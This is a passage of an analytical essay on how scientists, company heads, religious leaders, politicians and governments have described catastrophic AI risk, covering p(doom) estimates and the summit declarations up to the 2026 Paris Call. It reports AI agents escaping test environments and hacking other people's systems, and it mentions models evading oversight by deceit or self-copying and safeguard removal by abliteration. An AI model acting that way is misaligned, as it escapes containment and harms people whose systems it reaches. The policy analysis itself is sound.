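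Gebru and her colleagues argued that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from what companies are doing now. They pointed to worker exploitation, data taken on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. In their view, people choose to build and deploy these systems, so regulators should hold those people responsible rather than treat the technology as if it had a will of its own. Their claim that the letter addressed none of the existing harms was too strong, since its drafters had raised propaganda and job losses and asked for liability rules, but the drafters had treated these harms mostly as future problems.

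The Center for AI Safety anticipated this criticism when it released the sentence on extinction two months later. Its press release called it crucial to address harms that people already feel, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said governments also had to confront the threat to human existence. Many measures would serve both purposes. For example, an auditor with access to a company's models can test them for discrimination and for dangerous capabilities. But the 22-word statement that people signed and newspapers reprinted included nothing about existing harms or these shared measures.

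Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then rated their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

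This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about more than one kind of risk at a time. It doesn't settle the larger complaint, which was also about regulators and companies. Lawmakers have limited time and research funders have limited money, so they can neglect one problem for another even if voters care about both. Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of news coverage.

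Campaigners have since given present harms more space. The Global Call's list of dangers includes disinformation and human rights violations, and Kate Crawford, a researcher known for her work on AI's harms to workers and the environment, signed the call. The longer list could in turn distract from catastrophic risks. Governments could agree to ban AI-generated images of child abuse, one of the campaign's examples, and present the ban as a red line without having done anything about loss of control.

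## Warnings by scientists, company heads and politicians in their own names

People choose their own words in interviews, essays and speeches, so they are often more specific than a joint letter can be about what they fear, how likely they think it is, and why. They also speak as employees, investors or politicians, and critics suspect that some have other motives for sounding alarmed.

### The scientists

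Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and spent a decade at Google. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had resigned. He told the paper he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. The same day he posted that he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without having to consider how this affected Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

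Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about the dangers of AI partly because computers share knowledge so easily. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn from different material and pool the results by copying numbers, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, in words. In December 2024, the month he received the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. He knew of a baby controlling its mother, but almost no other case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. By August 2025 he was using this example to propose that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts, though nobody yet knows how.

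Yoshua Bengio changed his view in the same months. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* he says he is among the researchers who find it psychologically hard to accept that their work, long seen as good for humanity, might do severe harm. He argues that the disagreement among experts is a reason to study the danger, because it shows how uncertain everyone is. In 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

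Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thinks people who expect machines to take over are projecting human nature onto them. In his view, evolution gave humans a drive to dominate, and intelligence alone does not produce one. He also argued that nobody could yet make human-level AI safe, because nobody knew how to build it. He compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made jets very reliable, and he expects the same of AI.

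LeCun's point about domination does not answer the theory of instrumental convergence, because a system with no drive to dominate could still seek power as a means to another goal. His comparison with 1930 was stronger in 2023 than it is now that AI systems are solving major open problems in mathematics. The history of jets is also less reassuring than it sounds, because engineers learned from crashes. The economists Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) that trial and error would not work with an AI powerful enough to take control, because people could not correct it afterwards. LeCun would reply that engineers will build such systems gradually and fix weaker versions first. Much of the dispute is about whether the failures of weaker systems will resemble those of stronger ones.

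### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

People in AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The best-known answers look similar:

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Unclear |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | None |
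| Elon Musk | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

Growiec and Prettner write that p(doom) typically means the chance of human extinction this century. Only Hinton's answer comes close to that definition, and the period it covers ends decades earlier. If the risk stayed the same every year, 15% over 30 years would become about a third by 2100. If nearly all the danger came while people were first building superintelligence, the figure for 2100 might still be close to 15%. The event Amodei described could include a collapse that most people survived.

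Some estimates also assume that superintelligence arrives. If someone puts the chance of its arrival this century at 50%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 20%, their overall p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Two people who hold these same views could therefore report different figures, one quoting 20% and the other 10%.

Bengio explained to Australia's ABC how he reached his figure of 20%. He estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a more than 50% chance that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity on a large scale, and about a 50% chance that the defence would fail. Multiplying the three gives 20% if the second probability is 80%, but 15% if it is 60%.

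The risk estimates aren't independent of one another. Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton, so his figure adds little to Hinton's. Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave 10% to 20% to allow for the opinions of people who were less worried. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, declined in 2025 to give a number because it would imply a precision that nobody has, but called the risk "definitely non-zero".

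The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that p(doom) estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past AI extinctions to count and no accepted theory for calculating the risk. Growiec and Prettner think a rough number is enough for some purposes. In their model, a planner acting for all humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might decide not to build the technology at all. This conclusion can reverse if greater wealth keeps improving people's lives without limit, because a rich enough future would then be worth the risk.

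### Company heads who warn and build

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI ten months later. In January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

That May, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two co-founders gave two reasons for building the technology despite the risk. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought that trying to stop it would itself be risky and difficult, because costs were falling and more groups were working on it. The second reason resembles what Hinton told the New York Times about his life's work, that "if I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Each company may be right that others would continue without it, but that does not show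 that the companies and governments involved could not stop together.

OpenAI's language has since moved from extinction towards control and power. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports the company's wording in November 2025. The following April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that a good outcome "is not guaranteed" and discussed who will hold power. This worry is broader than extinction, and voters and investors may find it easier to discuss.

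Musk has warned of an existential threat from AI since 2014 and founded his own AI company in 2023. He argued that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones and that a company looking for the truth would build safer AI. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic with colleagues who wanted more emphasis on safety. They argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have cautious developers at the front. Each new cautious developer also increases the competition the others face.

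### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Most of these warnings concern AI that takes control against people's wishes. In autumn 2026, executives began to argue about whether people should hand over control voluntarily. Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that there was a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people shared this view because the outcome seemed inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adding that the views were his own.

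*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He did not want this but preferred it to everyone dying. Both outcomes could be existential catastrophes by the usual definition. One anonymous remark can't show how common the attitude is.

Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in February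 that people should want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical" cases. But Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its story. Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even if that meant giving up some efficiency or security.

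The distinction is clear for driving a car or setting taxes, but less clear for an AI system that allocates hospital beds or decides who gets a loan. The distinction also leaves out gradual change. The economists Growiec and Prettner describe how people could lose control one task at a time. A firm that keeps humans in charge of decisions is slower than a rival that doesn't, so it has to hand over those decisions too or lose its customers. The two expect this loss of control to be irreversible, even though no one would have chosen it.

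Amodei's rivals took a similar position. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Musk has been more fatalistic, predicting that humans will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, 2026).

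Five days later, OpenAI made a more concrete proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, give human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence gets ahead of people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. The two want companies to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show they have enough safeguards before passing each one.

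Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. The score is easy to compute, but it does not directly measure whether a model can deceive its developers or act on its own. Altman and Brockman add that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the danger they describe. They do not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

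### Whether the warnings are marketing or lobbying

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team, said in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Heavy regulation would burden small developers more than large ones. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" the same month. Other critics see the warnings as advertising, because saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful.

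The dates are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that company heads warn about AI to protect their products from competitors. Altman gave his starkest warning before OpenAI existed, and Musk gave his nine years before he founded xAI, so neither man was protecting a product at the time. An early warning could still be useful for attracting staff and donors.

Their record on regulation is mixed. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. In the essay of the same month, he and his co-founders said that governments should not apply similar standards to "technology far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. This exemption would spare small competitors, which is hard to reconcile with Ng's theory, but it would also spare products that OpenAI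 was already selling. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted licensing as a barrier to rivals, it would presumably have kept asking for it.

The charge that these warnings are marketing is harder to dismiss, because companies can gain a reputation for responsibility while doing little to earn it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this "safety washing" and cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, in which no company scored above a D for its planning on existential safety. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns against the companies' plans, but the gap between the warnings and the grades is large. Amodei said in November 2026 that AI's role in building its successors may need limits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes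 that Anthropic's model was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September and speeding up work on the next model.

Amodei also had shareholders to consider. A photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026) shows him at the Nasdaq for the company's listing on 19 November, six days before his reply to Axios. But alarming talk can be bad for business. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by colleagues who talk of handing over decisions, because they fear it feeds a public backlash.

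Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than words. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage is hard for outsiders to judge.

Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Bengio, who has spent his career at a university, acknowledges that commercial interests may influence what people say about AI risk. Those interests can lead people to play down the risk as well as exaggerate it. LeCun, for example, worked for a company that strict rules would have harmed. Readers also cannot tell from a speaker's motive whether a warning is true. The company heads' statements show that they are willing to be associated with the idea, but the scientists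 who gave up income or reputation to issue similar warnings are more credible.

### The Vatican

*Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note written by two Vatican departments and approved by Pope Francis in January 2025, raises the subject in a passage on war. It says it is "a small step" from weapons that kill autonomously to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports that some AI researchers therefore see an "existential risk", and says this danger "demands serious attention". The note uses the term more broadly than Bostrom does, to cover threats to "entire regions" as well as to humanity. The next paragraph calls deliberate misuse the "more immediate and pressing concern" and describes AI as an extension of human power, like any tool.

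Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about AI. In this formal letter on Church teaching, he argues that technology must serve humanity and not concentrate power, according to Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish in *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*. He presented the encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

On 28 August 2026 Leo told a group of public administration specialists that a serious problem today is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". Hale (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*, reports that he also asked whether humanity might become the "victim of its own inventions". His complaint about life-and-death decisions is almost the reverse of what Amodei said in February. Leo was describing something that already happens, and it would trouble him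 even if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

### Politicians

Two leaders quoted the 2023 sentence on extinction in major speeches. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it on 26 October, a few days before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit. He said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that this was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now". He added that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Both leaders attributed the claim about extinction to experts, which let them act on it without giving a probability of their own.

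At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 warning back to him and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear. Other members of Congress have since been more direct. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of a superintelligent system. Senator Bernie Sanders has warned that AI could escape human control and threaten the whole human race, citing experts who fear this.

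ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, runs the largest organised effort among legislators. Its *Superintelligent AI* lists more than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones as supporters. The British supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds. They would make up less than a tenth of the two houses of Parliament even if all of them sat at Westminster.

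The British lawmakers endorsed a statement that repeats the experts' warning about extinction but calls for binding government regulation of the most powerful systems rather than a ban. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, wrote separately that the risks could be "catastrophic—even existential" and that control must come first. He would presumably accept superintelligence if someone could show how to control it.

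The list also reflects successful lobbying. ControlAI says that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks, and that it has briefed more than 400 of them in four countries since November 2024. It also says that supporters signed partly because they had received thousands of messages from the public. The arguments probably persuaded some of them, while others may have signed because it was an easy way to please constituents.

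There is little evidence of what legislators privately believe. Speeches and signatures come from those who chose to speak, and politicians have reasons both to exaggerate a fear and to hide one. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Because these were local officials, their answers are weak evidence of how members of a national legislature rate the risk of extinction.

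## Declarations by governments

Politicians can choose their own words in a speech, but governments issuing a joint declaration must agree on the wording. Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments produced six main texts, or sets of texts, on advanced AI, none of them legally binding. Only the earliest contains the word "catastrophic", and none mentions extinction.

### Bletchley and Seoul

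In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. All 28 countries taking part, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. Britain had not invited Russia.

The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. They gave no probability and did not define a catastrophe. Because "even" marks catastrophe as the extreme case, a government that expected only serious harm could also sign. They attributed the danger to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that AI systems might not do what people want.

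They made modest promises to identify risks of shared concern, study them together and develop their own policies, which could differ by country. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release.

South Korea and Britain held the next summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The following day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign.

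The ministers wrote of "severe" rather than catastrophic risks, but they were more specific about the sources of danger. A model could pose a severe risk if it gave people meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Engineers can test a model for behaviour such as copying itself, which they cannot do for catastrophe. The ministers also hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit for thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe unless somebody reduced them.

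Sixteen companies went further in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they signed at the same summit. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

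This is the strongest promise in the six sets of texts, since it could oblige a company to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, so a company that wanted to avoid stopping could set them high. Some signatories did not publish a framework. METR, which evaluates AI models, had counted 12 developers with published frameworks by the end of 2025.

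### Paris and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the name. About 60 governments and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement does not use the terms "catastrophic" or "loss of control", or mention the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. The signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the companies' commitments, and promised to keep addressing the risks that AI poses to reliable information. Most of their new plans concerned access to AI, its energy use and its effects on work.

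The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. In his speech at the summit, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain agreed with much of the text but wanted more in it about danger. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security.

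Eighty-eight countries and international organisations signed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, far more than signed any of the others. The United States signed this one, although it still rejected global governance of AI. The declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and backed voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy and a network of scientific institutions. It did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. Governments could sign it whatever their view of those dangers, and without having to change any policy.

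### How agreement changes the wording

Any government can refuse to sign a declaration, so the host of a negotiation has a reason to remove whatever a government objects to. Suppose 30 governments are discussing a sentence about extinction and two of them find the idea absurd. The host can delete the word "extinction", qualify it, or publish the text without those two governments. Deleting the word is usually easiest, because the public never learns that it was there, whereas the press reports a missing signature.

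Negotiators can add clauses to a declaration more easily than they can keep strong wording in it. Hardly any government will refuse to sign because of a clause about energy or access to technology, and such a clause may attract countries that would otherwise have stayed away. The text therefore tends to become longer and milder, until catastrophic risk is one subject among many or is not mentioned at all.

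Drafters can also keep a difficult subject in a declaration by choosing words that governments interpret differently. Nearly everyone can support "human control", because to one government it may mean an off switch, to another state supervision of companies, and to a third a soldier's approval before a weapon fires. Drafters can also attribute a warning to experts, as von der Leyen and Sunak did in their speeches, so that a sceptical government can still sign the declaration.

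The United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic" in a 2023 declaration, when either could have objected. This is better evidence of shared official concern than a speech by one president. The absence of a word is much weaker evidence of what governments believe, because it may mean that nobody believed in the danger or that one influential government did not want to mention it.

### What alarmed governments in summer 2026

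In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked real systems belonging to other people, according to a Reuters report that December. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies test agents' hacking skills in closed environments to contain any damage.

These incidents were failures of containment. The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control applies only if people have no clear path to regaining control, and OpenAI was able to pause its training and testing after the escape it reported. But the incidents made the problem harder to dismiss as speculation. According to The Next Web, the European Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned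 formal investigations.

The companies' own staff were also warning about the risks. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) describes a post from early September by Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, and that he thought the chance of this happening within the next decade was more than 10%. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed a petition to slow development. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also issued warnings.

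The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, found it striking that the heads of the three largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own firms. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. He was already in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response.

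Støre's comparison is a good argument for taking the warnings seriously, but it also shows how little Norway could do alone. A government can intervene in an arms company on its own territory. The companies he was talking about are American, and his government has no power to inspect their laboratories or stop their training runs.

### *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*

Five days after NTB published Støre's remarks, he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page joint call with 20 other leaders. The leaders begin with AI's potential to improve lives, then warn of "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". This wording implies that good management would be enough, which some of the scientists they cite would dispute.

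In the first of two sentences giving reasons to act now, the leaders write that capable AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They do not name the companies or say how much damage followed. The leaders in 2026 could nevertheless point to something AI systems had already done, while governments at Bletchley wrote about harm that AI might do.

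In the second sentence of the call, the leaders cite warnings by "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Hubinger had written about the death of everyone on Earth, but the call does not contain the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction".

The Finnish president's office published the call and its own announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), on the same day. The announcement, which unlike the call did not need the approval of 22 leaders, uses the stronger term "existential". It cites the UN secretary-general as naming uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks now facing humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. This is a looser use of the term than Bostrom's, since few people expect inequality to end humanity or ruin its future for good. According to the announcement,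 companies should also draw up transparent mechanisms to ensure that AI development does not threaten human development, a purpose the call does not mention.

The central sentence of the call is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." It covers all AI, although the title refers only to frontier models. "Direction" suggests that people set the goals, "oversight" that they can see what a system is doing, and "control" that they can change or stop it. The leaders do not define these terms or say which humans should be in charge, so a company whose managers had full control of a very powerful system would satisfy the sentence.

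Three demands follow, each aimed at a different group:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
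- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The "mandatory" tests are part of a protocol that companies are to write themselves, not a legal requirement, so a company can later drop them. Testing before deployment would also not prevent the kind of incident that prompted the call. The agents had escaped during testing, before anyone decided whether to release them, so the tests themselves need safeguards.

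The leaders' demand to governments was partly addressed to themselves. They called for shared reporting of incidents but did not promise to report any. The wording on access to expertise probably helped to attract countries such as Kenya and South Africa, which might otherwise have seen the call as a plan by rich countries to restrict a technology that poorer ones had barely begun to use. The leaders made the same point earlier, when they called for stronger oversight without a wider gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. The wording grew broader to suit a broad group, but it also has a practical purpose, because a country that cannot evaluate a model has to trust the seller.

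The proposal for an institution is the most ambitious part but the most weakly worded, since exploring an idea commits nobody to carrying it out. Stubb was firmer in the Finnish announcement, where he urged UN members to act so that such institutions would exist. The thresholds, last mentioned in the Seoul texts, reappear without numbers. A meeting alone would not stop a training run, and the leaders do not say what states should do after they have met.

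Even sympathetic news reports changed the meaning of this part. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) included a summary from NTB in which the institution would summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, the institution would convene states in general once a threshold had been passed, whoever had passed it.

In the call, the leaders also ask for less than some of the executives behind it wanted. According to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, several heads of large AI companies had said in the preceding weeks that development needed to slow down. Altman had fully supported Amodei on this. The leaders cite the executives' concern about pace but do not ask for slower development. Støre came closer to asking for this in his own statement, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control.

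Stubb presented a choice between competing, cooperating and a third option, and preferred cooperation. The third option is to withdraw in the Finnish version of his statement, but to slow development in the Norwegian version. Only readers of the Norwegian version would therefore have reason to conclude that he had considered a slowdown and decided against it.

NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, asked the country's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what such a call changes. He conceded that the question was fair but said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, because a few companies in a few countries are doing the most advanced work. His answer is reasonable for Norway, but it applies less well to the countries where those companies are based, whose governments did not sign.

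### Who signed the September call, and how many

News reports and official pages give different totals. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published a list of 22 names, which the Finnish announcement described as "22 leaders from 20 countries". Both numbers are correct, but only 21 of the leaders represent countries, since Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Those 21 come from 20 countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

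A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined overnight, since the call remained open, or someone may have subtracted von der Leyen from the 22 names without noticing that Finland appears twice.

By 2 November the number had grown to about 30 countries, including Norway, Canada, South Africa and several EU members, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The Slovak news site refers only to a call for action on AI safety, but it probably means the September call, since the countries match that list and the Paris Call did not yet exist. By then Norway was asking the EU to concentrate on concrete results.

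Most signatories were heads of state or government, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. On 22 September, Stanciuc named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies build nearly all the leading models.

The six did not all stay away for the same reason. The United States objects to international governance of AI in general, and the call proposes an international institution. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. France was to host its own meeting seven weeks later. Britain and France may have preferred to sign a text they had shaped, and both went on to sign the Paris Call, as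 did Japan. That declaration mentions the September call approvingly, so these three governments can't have objected strongly to its aims.

### The Paris Call names misalignment

The text produced by President Emmanuel Macron's meeting on 9 November 2026 is more specific than the one from September. In it, governments and companies wrote that their common framework for evaluating frontier models should focus on "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

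Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users want. The Bletchley signatories had referred to the idea indirectly, and the leaders in September had described its possible effects. The Paris signatories used the researchers' own term and put it in the operative part of the text, where it determines what evaluators should look for.

Several things probably made this possible. The group was small, so fewer governments could object. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already used the term in their own safety work, and the EU's code of practice had made loss of control an official category of risk in three of the signatory countries. The summer's incidents also gave the participants something concrete to discuss. Even so, the wording on the scale of harm remained mild. The text refers to "serious harm", "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic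 risks", but not to catastrophe or extinction.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations, and notes that more could still join. By the next morning, the list on Government.nl had added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and no longer included Sakana AI, a Japanese firm, which left nine countries and nine companies. Although Stanciuc's report appeared that evening, its count of six countries and ten companies matches the first day's list.

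The wording also varies between copies. In the Canadian copy, participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée and Dutch copies add "verification", which means checking that companies or states do what they have promised. Canada published its copy about an hour before France did, so the word may have been a late addition.

The four civil society signatories were Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. In September AI Safety Connect had asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely, but the Paris Call contains no such limit. An organisation may sign a text as a step forward even if it thinks the text should go further, so these signatures don't refute the French group CeSIA's complaint that the call is too weak.

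### What the signatories in Paris promised

The verbs roughly indicate how firm each promise is. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down. They only "recognize" the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time and protecting researchers who report problems. They "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration (editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests). But they also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Some signatories, such as Mistral AI, publish such models.

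The promise about shutdown is the most useful of these because it covers "training and internal use", which includes the stage at which the summer's agents escaped. The September demand for testing before deployment does not cover that stage. But developers promise only to shut down operations "within their control". If an agent copied itself to a stranger's server, its developer might be unable to switch off the copy, and the promise would then fail in the situation that "loss of control" describes. A developer might likewise be unable to shut down an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it.

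Two qualifications weaken the promise on outside testing. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording requires nothing new of a company that already lets in outside evaluators, and a company that refuses them could argue that refusal is its existing practice.

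The signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but these are standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the commitment has no effect in a country without any. Policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, both to protect the victims and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

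Governments promised to offer confidential channels to whistleblowers, including company employees, who want to report systemic risks. Together with the companies, they agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which would let outsiders compare models from different developers. The signatories see value in sharing information about "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, but they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

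In Seoul, companies agreed not to build a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Paris Call states the danger more clearly, but the developers' promises in it are weaker in one respect, because it sets no point at which a company must stop.

### Who was missing in November

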